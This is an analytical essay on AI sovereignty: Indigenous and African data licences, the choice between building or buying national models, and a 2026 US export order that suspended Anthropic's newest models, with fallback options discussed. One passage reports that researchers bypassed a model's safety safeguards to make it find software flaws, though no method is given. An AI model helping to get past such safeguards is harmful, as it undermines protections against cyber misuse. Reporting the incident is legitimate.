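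The station has since enlarged its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of words the program invented, and N the number of words spoken. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The team, who all work at Te Hiku, also switched to a better type of model in that time, so the extra data does not explain all of the improvement.

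Te Hiku bases its rules on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under its Kaitiakitanga Licence, the station cares for the data on behalf of the people it came from and does not own it, and any benefit must go back to them. Te Hiku does not publish its Māori data, and decides on each request according to Māori custom. It rejects ordinary open-source release because, it argues, most Indigenous people lack the computers and money to profit from it, so by opening their data "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

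Te Hiku does let outsiders use its tools over the internet, on strict terms. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists what the licence for that service forbids:

- surveillance and tracking
- building collections of Māori text or speech
- mining Māori data
- anything else that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

Users must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access. Unusually, it bans building collections, which stops a company from sending thousands of hours of audio through Te Hiku's recogniser and using the transcripts to train a competing model.

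However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and Māori is also spoken on television, on YouTube and in private phone calls. Kukutai, a Māori scholar and a cofounder of the Māori data sovereignty network, concedes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy rights. As of 2022, only Te Hiku had used the Kaitiakitanga Licence.

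### Masakhane and the African licences

Masakhane began as a volunteer network for machine translation that grew out of the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers. Its members work across the continent, and the affiliations listed in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) include Google, South Africa's parliament and a dental college in Enugu, Nigeria. For an early paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the members listed the authors in random order after the symbol ∀, "for all", which represents the whole community.

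The network at first shared its work openly, as academics usually do, but some members came to doubt that this was fair. In Namibia, researchers and local speakers produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group never released the sentences because it could find no licence that would benefit the people who had made them. African lawyers and developers have since written two licences to fill this gap.

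Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which lets anyone use a dataset if they credit its makers and share any modified version on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also give something back before they start. The dataset's providers decide what to ask for, such as money, computing time, training or a share in the project. Accounts of the commercial terms differ. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes limits on where users may sell products, but Tarkowski's *NOODL* (2026) finds no general commercial restriction in the legal text.

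Tarkowski, in a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, is sympathetic to the NOODL licence but identifies gaps in it. The World Bank does not class China as high-income, so Alibaba would owe nothing for uses that Google would have to pay for. It is unclear how a community would discover a breach or what it could do about one. By April 2026 only one dataset used the licence, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million Kenyans speak. Its contributors chose the licence themselves in workshops on how to share their recordings.

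The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and partners who include Masakhane members, exempts African companies from its fee for commercial use. Research use is free, and all commercial users must sign a separate agreement. A company counts as African if its headquarters are in an African country or its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go into recording more isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, other African languages, which creates more paid work for speakers.

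Rajab and colleagues project that this cycle could turn 10 hours of isiXhosa speech into 893 within a year, but their assumptions do not seem to support that. They assume monthly licence income starts at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grows by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months, that adds up to about 16% of the original cost (3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%)), which would pay for less than two more hours at the same price. The scheme may still be a fair way to divide income, but it is unlikely to finance a language's data by itself.

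Most of the money comes from elsewhere. The Masakhane African Languages Hub, a funding body that grew out of the network, received over 800 applications for its LINGUA Africa programme and chose 26 projects in more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages (Whitehead, 2026, *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages*). Its partners on the programme are the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google's charitable arm. Okorie complains that funders of African datasets typically insist on a public-domain release, which would rule out both new licences. A community can therefore run a project day to day while a foreign donor has already decided what the community cares about most, the terms on which others can use its data.

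### What responsible AI for a community means

Saito and colleagues listed "responsible AI" for the builders' own community among the motives for local models. The phrase can mean very little, but these groups have given it practical meaning through their work.

Consent is the most basic element, and it involves more than a signature. Okorie found in workshops that many language researchers were using open licences they did not fully understand. People who give away their recordings under such a licence can hardly foresee how the recordings will be used. One speaker also cannot always consent for everyone, since a dialect belongs to others too. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025) describes a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect that a master's student at the university created in 2025. The student's supervisor, Te Taka Keegan, has not released the voice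 to the public. Keegan is discussing its guardianship with three tribes because, in Keegan's view, it should "sit with them" and not with the university, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University (2026).

Fair treatment matters for the people who record, label and check data. Chatham House describes how AI companies outsource labelling, often for low pay, to workers who must read and watch abusive material that damages their mental health. Lelapa's partners paid their isiXhosa readers, and NOODL's designers encourage projects to record each contributor's role and percentage share in a "split sheet", as songwriters do. Te Hiku goes further and puts Indigenous staff in charge of the work, and they hold 9 of the 11 posts in its data science project.

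Local evaluation means that speakers judge whether a system is good enough. Native speakers in Te Hiku's region pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say *hakarongo* for the word spelled *whakarongo*, "to listen". A new version of Te Hiku's recogniser had a better word error rate than the old one but no longer handled this pronunciation. It turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which is meaningless. Engineers who looked only at the score would have released it, but Te Hiku's language specialists refused because it failed the tribes that own the station. They accepted another new fault, a confusion between two short words, because either word gave a grammatical sentence.

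The team suspected that 930 additional hours of English in the training data had caused the fault by strengthening the usual English link between the sound and the letter "h". They added about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between the two languages, and the fault went away. A foreign provider could do the same, but it would have to learn of the problem and care enough about a few thousand speakers to fix it.

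Formal channels for complaint are less developed. The licences protect a community against outsiders who misuse its data, but a speaker who disagrees with the guardian needs some other remedy. At Te Hiku, the speaker could presumably go to the trustees who represent the five tribes. In a network as wide as Masakhane, it is less clear who is accountable to whom. Chenai Chair, who directs the Hub, says in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that communities now have oversight of decisions, but their members may miss the meetings because they cannot get a visa or afford the flight.

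### The problem of scale

The strongest objection to community control is that language models need enormous amounts of text, and small communities have little. When University of Waikato researchers tried out models for Māori, they used a Māori Bible, historical newspapers and parliamentary debates, and filled the gap partly by translating English training examples with Google Translate. Volunteers could not plausibly expand such a collection to trillions of tokens.

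Restrictive licences may make the shortage worse. The Center for Global Development points out that any number of people can use the same data without leaving less for others. If a community charges for its recordings, some developers will leave them out, and its speakers will get poorer service from those developers' models. The Center also considers project-by-project collection unsustainable and proposes a central fund that pays people for useful data, which all developers could then use.

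The two arguments conflict here. On the public-service argument, isiXhosa speakers gain if OpenAI has the recordings, and the more widely the recordings circulate the better. NOODL's designers answer that equal access favours whoever already has the computers. A large company can combine African data with its other data and start selling a product before a firm in Nairobi has trained its first model. Both claims can be true, so a community has to weigh better tools now against the chance of its own industry later. On the self-determination argument, the community should at least be the one to make that choice.

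On the question of scale, builders reply that they do not need a general-purpose model. A speech recogniser only has to connect sounds with spellings, so it can learn from hours of recordings. Te Hiku's first version used 310 hours. A researcher in the Cook Islands, where the language is related to Māori, started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of recordings. Rajab and colleagues adapted an open Meta model with under 8 hours of isiXhosa and reduced its word error rate from 35.6% to 31%, although they tested it on only 40 minutes of speech from two speakers. Speech recognisers may also be more useful than chatbots for languages that people seldom write.

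The reply is correct but incomplete. All three projects began with a model or data that others had built, and two of those starting points came from large American organisations. Te Hiku also had the advantage that the Māori population is fairly large and the language uses nearly the same alphabet as English. The Makah of the Pacific Northwest have about a dozen speakers left, and a single Makah word can express a whole English sentence, so existing methods may not work for the language at all.

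A narrow tool also has to work on the devices people already use. Māori speakers carry iPhones and Android phones, and only Apple and Google decide which languages the built-in assistants understand. Jones expects Te Hiku will eventually have to work with companies like these, and wrote the licence partly to have terms ready when it does.

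## The case for buying or adapting foreign models

Te Hiku Media has its own speech recogniser but still expects to need Apple and Google. Some policy analysts think most governments are in a similar position. They argue that if a country will depend on foreign companies whatever it does, it should put its money and its few specialists into choosing those companies carefully and using their models well. That means buying access to foreign models or adapting open-weight ones, and leaving pre-training to others.

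### Control without self-sufficiency

Tanner and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions about AI, so a country can have more or less of it. They examine the layers that an AI system needs, from minerals, energy and chips to models and applications, and conclude that almost no country can control them all. Europe imports over 80% of its technology. The United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips, and China, which comes closest to self-sufficiency, still makes weaker chips than Nvidia. A country that trains its own model on imported chips still depends on a foreign supplier.

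One recommended approach is "managed interdependence". For each layer of the AI stack, a government asks whether a disruption would hold up everything else, whether policy could improve its position within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether contracts or technical design could limit the damage. Suppose a health ministry wants software that summarises patient records. Losing the model would hurt, but several companies sell a suitable one, and the ministry can keep an open-weight model in reserve. A country without a supercomputer would struggle to train a competitive model in five years, so these answers favour adapting an existing one. Switzerland, which already had the Alps supercomputer, could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

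India spreads its dependence across several suppliers. Its public digital services run on clouds from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Indian company ESDS, and it is exploring other makers' chips alongside Nvidia's. This protects India against a price rise or breakdown at one company, but much less against a US government order, which could apply to all three American clouds at once.

In the newsletter essay *Sovereign AI*, Chau (2026) argues that people confuse owning technology with being able to govern it. A ministry might own its model but have no rules on when a caseworker may rely on its answers. Another ministry that rents a model, tests it every month and checks its output would have more control over what happens to citizens.

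Both think tanks behind the report by Tanner and colleagues receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which gain when governments buy models, though the report states that donations did not influence its findings. Lu and colleagues, some of whom have trained national models themselves, give similar advice. They say that a government short of money or expertise will often do better to post-train an existing open model, and that a country whose economy depends on farming or mining may sensibly choose to use AI rather than build it.

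The other part of the argument is that building a local model can waste public money. If officials find the model worse than ChatGPT, they will avoid it and public services will not improve. Tanner and colleagues warn of "stranded" investment in systems that are used too little to justify their cost. The money could have paid for training staff, cleaning up databases or building applications, where they think most countries have the best chance of adding something of their own.

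Poland's government allocated 14.5 million zloty (€3.5 million) to developing a national model, PLLuM, and a further 19 million zloty to putting it into public administration, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland launches Polish large language model* (2025). Adoption got the larger share partly because Poland did not start from scratch. *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026), a training-data summary from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes the smallest version as continued pre-training of an existing model, and another version has "Llama" in its name. Building competes more with adoption when a country trains a model from scratch. Apertus takes up a significant share of the public computing available to the Swiss AI Initiative, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, told Swissinfo that people disagree about that allocation.

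### Ageing and upkeep

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but laws, users' expectations and rival models keep changing. Retrieval can partly make up for missing knowledge by supplying a new law along with the question, but it cannot make a model reason better or operate other software more reliably. Citizens and officials notice these weaknesses because they compare the government's assistant with the one on their phones. Lu and colleagues warn that a government model can become outdated within a few months and gradually lose its users.

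When a commercial provider replaces its model, as the large ones often do within a year, customers only have to retest their systems, but a government with its own model has to pay for the next one. National builders already replace their models nearly as often. AI Singapore released its first SEA-LION in late 2023 and version 4.5 in May 2026, which makes four replacements in about thirty months. Apertus 1.5 came ten months after the original, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027. A government that funds a national model as a single project will probably own an obsolete one before the project ends.

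Training a model to a given level is getting cheaper, which also lowers the cost of upkeep. Lu and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run cost about $5.6 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of earlier efforts on that scale. They conclude that a government might rationally buy a model now and build its own in a few years.

How much falling training costs help a government that builds its own model depends on what it wants to maintain. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability halves every year. A model that costs 10 million to train this year could be matched for 5 million next year and 2.5 million the year after, so three yearly versions would cost 17.5 million instead of 30 million. A fixed level of ability may be enough for a translation service. But a government that wants to stay one year behind the frontier has to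 reach a higher level with each version, and its costs may not fall at all. Falling costs also help buyers, who can get the same ability more cheaply from a vendor, or free in an open-weight model.

The objection that local models soon become outdated is strong against a national rival to ChatGPT but fairly weak against a tool with a narrow job. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds on Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. The canton of Ticino still chose Apertus for translation.

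Builders who adapt other developers' models can leave much of the upkeep to those developers. AI Singapore has made versions of SEA-LION from Meta's, Google's and Alibaba's models, and from Apertus. Its training data and tests remain useful after any one of these models is replaced. The team built its own set of tests, SEA-HELM, because it could find no good ones for Lao or Khmer. Governments can also use such tests to compare models they buy. This approach works as long as the large companies keep publishing their models' weights.

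### Who uses national models

Opponents of building national models predict that people will ignore them when better models are easily available. Published figures are too limited to test this prediction fully.

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Lavrovsky knows of over a hundred derivative versions and at least 70 outside deployments, or about one deployment for every 57,000 downloads. Lavrovsky cannot know of every deployment, but the gap suggests that download counts are a poor measure of use. One developer may download the file repeatedly without building anything, and a single copy on a canton's server can serve hundreds of staff.

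Companies that have tried Apertus disagree about it, largely because they want it for different tasks. Artificialy often prefers it for clients' translations, especially between Switzerland's national languages or for sensitive documents. "We're not doing charity," its head of deep learning told Swissinfo. The migration office benefits most from Ticino's translation service, which also handles Romanian and Ukrainian, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026).

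Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, which answers residents' questions about the city, but has not yet used the model for a client. Liip found that version 1.5 follows instructions better and more readily declines to answer when it lacks information, but still trails commercial models on faithfulness, the extent to which the sources support every part of an answer. One error, a wrong population figure for Zurich, occurred because the search software failed to pick the most recent source. A better model would not have fixed that, which supports the view that governments should spend more on the systems around a model.

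PLLuM, a Polish language model, powers an assistant in mObywatel, the state's existing app for identity documents and public services, according to the OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026). Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists the assistant among the functions available by the end of 2025. The app has over 12 million users, according to the Government of Poland's *Expanding Digital Public Services through "mObywatel"*, but some of them may not have used the assistant. Another Polish model, Bielik, has been downloaded 2.8 million times by its makers' count, according to Sebastian Kondracki's article *Bielik*. Neither figure shows how many people use the models regularly.

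Public projects also fail outright. Lu and colleagues describe a legal chatbot that New York City spent over $600,000 developing and shut down after it gave unreliable advice. They suggest that a dependable commercial model with retrieval may be safer for such work. A city chatbot is a much smaller project than a national model, so its failure is weak evidence about whether countries can train models, but a national model that gave citizens bad legal advice would presumably be shut down too.

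### Iceland's partnership with OpenAI

Iceland tried to improve a foreign model instead of building its own. The state takes its language seriously enough to coin native words for new inventions, such as *tölva* ("number prophetess") for computer. On the initiative of its then president, Guðni Th. Jóhannesson, the country began working with OpenAI on GPT-4, according to the company's *Government of Iceland*. Icelandic became the first language other than English that OpenAI included in the model's development, according to *The land of AI and fire* (Thorsson, 2023).

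The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) reports that 40 volunteers had spent several weeks on the work, and that GPT-4 was "much more proficient" in Icelandic than earlier models. The government was an interested party and made this judgement in the week of the release. GPT-4 was also better than its predecessors at most things, so the volunteers' contribution is hard to separate from the general improvement. Still, *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, draws on lessons from the collaboration to propose a playbook for other less-resourced languages.

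Iceland has relations with American companies besides OpenAI. Anthropic later announced a national pilot with Iceland's teachers, and Microsoft gave about six million krónur (roughly US$50,000) to a language technology project that the University of Iceland leads. Iceland also keeps some expertise at home, and this combination is close to what Tanner and colleagues recommend.

By the public-service argument, this looks like a good deal, since Iceland got a leading model that could write Icelandic in return for some weeks of volunteers' time. But OpenAI holds the weights and decides how much effort to put into Icelandic in its next model. Te Hiku, which refused to give Māori recordings to outside companies, would probably object to speakers improving a product that someone else owns and sells. Other countries may also find the deal hard to repeat, because OpenAI could present Icelandic as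 its first such partnership and would be less interested in small languages after dozens of similar requests.

### Sovereignty as a product

Another criticism is that "sovereign AI" has become a sales pitch. Vota (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, points out that its loudest advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips for these projects. Chau argues that when governments define sovereignty as owning models and data centres, smaller countries drift towards prestige projects in a contest that the largest companies are bound to win.

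*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares today's sellers of sovereign AI with the American and British companies that ran Middle Eastern oil before the producing countries nationalised it. The paper draws on histories of the oil industry, posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's blog from 2019 to December 2025, and material from large cloud companies and model makers.

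The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outsiders from that authority, and recognition by other states. A product can provide one of these without the others. For example, an American company's data centre in Frankfurt may keep data inside Germany, but the company can still switch the service off.

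The historical parallels with oil companies are often close. Aramco, then an American company, called its Saudi business a partnership and hired historians to present it as nation-building, because it needed the monarchy's support to get access to the oil. Nvidia also speaks of partnership and national leadership, and it has lobbied Japan's government to generate more power for AI. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over control with royalty formulas, which shifted the argument from who should run the industry to how to share the profit. Yew and colleagues see a similar move when cloud companies sell encryption as a "sovereignty control" but keep the ability to cut customers off.

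The most useful parallel with the oil industry is in training. Oil companies mostly taught local workers to operate particular machines and kept engineering and research elsewhere, so the producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalisation. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in production requires a licence that starts at $4,500 a year per chip. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for education in Estonia in early 2025. Programmes like these may teach people a great deal, but they also prepare them to be the companies' customers.

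Yew and colleagues admit that their comparison between oil and AI companies is imperfect. Oil companies came to extract a resource, while AI companies come to sell one, and oil exists only in certain places. They also decline to judge whether countries should join sovereign AI projects. Still, their history does not favour buying. If the danger is a foreign company that controls the technology on its own terms, a ministry that rents a model is more exposed than one that trains its own on Nvidia chips. Oil-producing countries gained power when they took control of production in the 1970s. The comparison is most useful as a warning against assuming that a product makes a country sovereign because its seller says so.

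### The builders' reply

Builders answer that they never set out to beat OpenAI. Lavrovsky describes Apertus as a foundation for others to adapt, and Singapore wanted the skills more than the model. Its team trained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, which gave it enough experience to judge when doing so no longer made sense. A government that had only bought models would have had to rely on a vendor for that judgment.

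However, those skills belong to a small number of people who can leave. Lu and colleagues note that losing a single lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years, and private companies can usually outbid a ministry. Buying can also build skills if the government makes it a condition of the contract. After nationalisation, Aramco scored its suppliers on how many Saudis they trained, what they paid in Saudi salaries and how much research they did in the country. Yew and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI contracts, such as whether local engineers can modify a model without the vendor's software.

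The claim that even a modest model gives a country bargaining power has less support. It is plausible among neighbouring countries, since Thailand and Indonesia joined Singapore in building data and training versions of SEA-LION. But Lu and colleagues give no example of a vendor offering better terms because a government had its own model, and Iceland got OpenAI's attention without one.

Many builders would settle for the more modest aim quoted in the headline of Gordon (2026), *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*: "You don't want to be tethered ..." A government can achieve that without pre-training a model, but it needs people who can test, adapt and host whichever open-weight model is best at the time, much as AI Singapore now does.

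## Does a local model protect against losing access?

Arguments against depending on one supplier usually rest on hypothetical emergencies, but a real one occurred in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the department lifted the order after 18 days. Other models kept running, so it is possible to work out what a ministry or hospital abroad could have used instead, and whether a local language model would have been the best choice.

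### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, for defending computer systems.

The department's letter arrived on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to Fable 5 too. Older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described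 the order as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

The government cited security. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, and officials feared that hostile actors could do the same. Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that weaker models, including its competitors', could also find such flaws. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the finding look minor.

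Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended, but Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) describes continuing restrictions that limited Mythos 5 to the original Glasswing participants.

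The US lifted the order with conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and delayed the full public launch, at the government's request rather than under an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". For a few days in late June, most foreign customers could use neither company's newest model.

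### Earlier interruptions

The United States had cut people off from American software before, through sanctions. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an executive order by President Trump. Adobe said it had to comply with the order, and resumed service within weeks, once it had a US licence. The paper also mentions Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has had no access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. A company that served him would risk breaking American law.

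In these cases, as in June, the supplier did not choose to leave, so a good contract or a friendly relationship with it gives a customer only limited protection. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Such a promise might shorten an interruption but may not prevent one. Anthropic disagreed with the order it received and still complied the same day.

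Suppliers also withdraw for their own reasons. OpenAI has shelved Stargate UK, a plan for British data centres that could run its models. A Stanford HAI study, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), suggests that OpenAI may be trying to show financial discipline before it sells shares to the public, and calls the decision a sharp blow to Britain's ambitions.

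### What governments did about it

European politicians reacted within a day. *Wake-up call*, by Rennolds, collects statements including one by Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who called AI an infrastructure that "others can unplug". Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, wrote "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had been piloting the model. Those pilots can't have lasted more than three days, so Europe mostly lost trials and plans, while established services kept running on older models.

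South Korea had more to lose because Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom were in Project Glasswing, and the state's internet security agency also had access to Mythos. The order disrupted their work against cyberattacks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*.

Experts disagreed about how to protect against losing access. The Decoder reported that some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argued for smaller, more efficient models (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power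 with countries such as Canada and Singapore. In India, proposals included a fund of $5 billion a year and wider use of open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

Most of the money since then is for programmes that governments began before June. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package, which proposed two laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, nine days before the order. In July it invited bids to build at least seven "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). But the Commission had planned to invite those bids in early 2026, as Mobile Europe reported. Its competition to train a European frontier model dates from February (European Commission, *Turning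 strategy into action*, 2026).

Britain also published its £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware just before the order (Blackman, *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, 2026). In December the government awarded the first contracts, worth £5.1 million, under a scheme for sovereign AI research. Of that, £2 million will go towards making models cheaper to run on British infrastructure (EconoTimes, *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million*, 2026). South Korea is continuing a contest among teams building national models and will choose the final two in February 2027 (Asia Business Daily, *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*).

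India's response is the easiest to trace to the order. The government asked its policy institute, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in the national AI strategy, according to the Free Press Journal. Telecom Live's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* reported that officials then began to overhaul the IndiaAI Mission and discussed a larger budget. By July their aim had shifted from securing access to one foreign model towards being able to evaluate, deploy and secure AI for government systems. This goal is more modest than building a national rival to Claude, and probably more useful. Business Today (2026) also presented the shortlisting of 12 Indian model projects as part of the response, but their funding comes from a budget the cabinet approved in March 2024.

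The order thus strengthened the case for existing plans. It may also have sped them up, though nobody can say by how much without knowing what governments would have spent anyway.

### Which fallback would have worked

The table compares the options for an organisation outside the United States that had used Fable 5 for ordinary office work. It assumes the last two models run on computers the organisation controls.

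| Fallback | Does the service continue? | Ability lost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Yes in June 2026, but not if an order covers the whole company | Small | Access and data, as before |
| Second American provider | Yes, unless Washington restricts both | Small | American orders, and data sent abroad |
| Provider in a third country | Yes | Varies widely | That country's orders, and data sent abroad |
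| Foreign open-weight model, hosted | Yes | Small to moderate | New chips, later versions, hidden behaviour |
| National model, hosted | Yes | Often large for general work, small for narrow tasks | New chips, and later versions of any foreign base model |

The older model, Opus 4.8, was the easiest fallback. Most customers' software had run on it until 9 June, so they did not have to retest anything. Anthropic also uses it as a substitute, and now sends it any request that Fable 5's safeguards block. But this fallback depends on the order being narrow. If Washington had barred foreigners from all of Anthropic's models, they would have lost Opus 4.8 too.

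A second American provider helps when the American government's quarrel is with one company, and such a quarrel may partly explain what happened in June. Earlier in the year the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available throughout. However, the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the government was concerned about frontier models in general. Europe's most credible alternative outside American control is the French company Mistral, but Nolan reports that its models lag behind the American ones.

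A government or community that hosts an open-weight model has no account that anyone can cancel. Switching to one would probably have meant only a modest loss of ability, because Chinese developers were already releasing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the disputed report. This is weak evidence about general ability, because the tests covered one narrow task that Anthropic wanted to show was routine.

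Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it, but may not be able to get new ones. The French AI and Digital Council sees growing distrust of open-weight models in the US government and says a bill under discussion in Congress could limit the sharing of weights. If it did, users would have to look elsewhere for a successor.

A hosted national model would also have kept running, again because its users control the computers and not because the model is local. National models are usually less capable than the best open-weight models or are adapted from them. Apertus, for example, was an estimated two years behind at release. The ability to train a national model would add protection later if foreign developers stopped publishing good weights, because a country with an experienced team and enough chips could then train the next version itself.

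Some local models still depend on foreign companies for hosting. Latam-GPT runs on an American company's cloud, so a US government order to that company could interrupt access to a model that Latin Americans built for themselves. Its builders have the weights and could move the model, but they would need another place to host it.

None of these fallbacks would have replaced Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model finds software flaws more effectively than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts. The Council of the EU acknowledges in a July 2026 document that open models can already improve Europe's cyber defences, but that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the Union. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that defenders and operators of essential services must have viable alternatives. A national model that is behind in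 general ability is unlikely to be one, which leaves the Korean agency's problem largely unsolved.

For ordinary work, it matters a great deal whether an organisation keeps the weaker hosted model in reserve or uses it every day. Suppose a benefits office drafts 10,000 letters a day with a foreign model, and the hosted model would make mistakes in an extra 5% of them, which staff must correct. Without a reserve, an 18-day interruption would leave 180,000 letters undrafted. If the office switches to the hosted model only for those 18 days, staff make 18 × 500 = 9,000 extra corrections. If it uses the hosted model all year to be safe, they make 365 × 500 = 182,500, more than the number of letters the interruption would have held up.

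On these invented numbers, a reserve is clearly better than a permanent switch. The result would change if interruptions lasted for months, if the two models were almost equally good, or if the office also wanted to keep its data at home. The reserve also needs computers and staff who have practised using it.

### The cloud and chips underneath

An organisation that hosts a model still needs machines, and American companies now sell machines and cloud services under the label "sovereign". Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and some smaller companies offer under this label. They found that the products often give customers real control over where their data is stored and which country's law applies, but leave them dependent on the same underlying technology.

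In the simplest kind of cloud service that Meinhardt and colleagues describe, the American company runs everything and adds software controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their data. This protects the data but would not keep the service running if access were cut off. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that by promising to fight suspension orders, Microsoft and Amazon implicitly admit that such orders could apply to them.

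In other cases a local company operates the cloud. In France, Thales has majority control of S3NS, which runs on Google's technology, and a French joint venture called Bleu uses Microsoft's. A local operator can block American demands for data because it answers to French law. It is less certain to keep the service running, since it still needs Google or Microsoft to supply the technology. Amazon's European cloud has staff who live in the EU, but Amazon owns it, so it has less legal protection against American demands.

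Governments most worried about a cut-off, mainly for defence and intelligence, buy systems with no connection to the supplier's global network. These should keep working after an order like the one in June, though Meinhardt and colleagues cite doubts about how complete the separation is in practice.

The study relies on public information, mostly the companies' own announcements, so it describes what they promise. Nobody has tested those promises in a real cut-off. Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google. The main finding is unflattering to those companies, which makes it somewhat easier to trust.

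Smaller "sovereign" companies have the same problem further down the supply chain. All those in the survey depend on foreign chip designs, chip factories, cloud partners or models. Chips already delivered keep working if relations worsen, but a country that cannot buy more cannot replace or expand its systems. American export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

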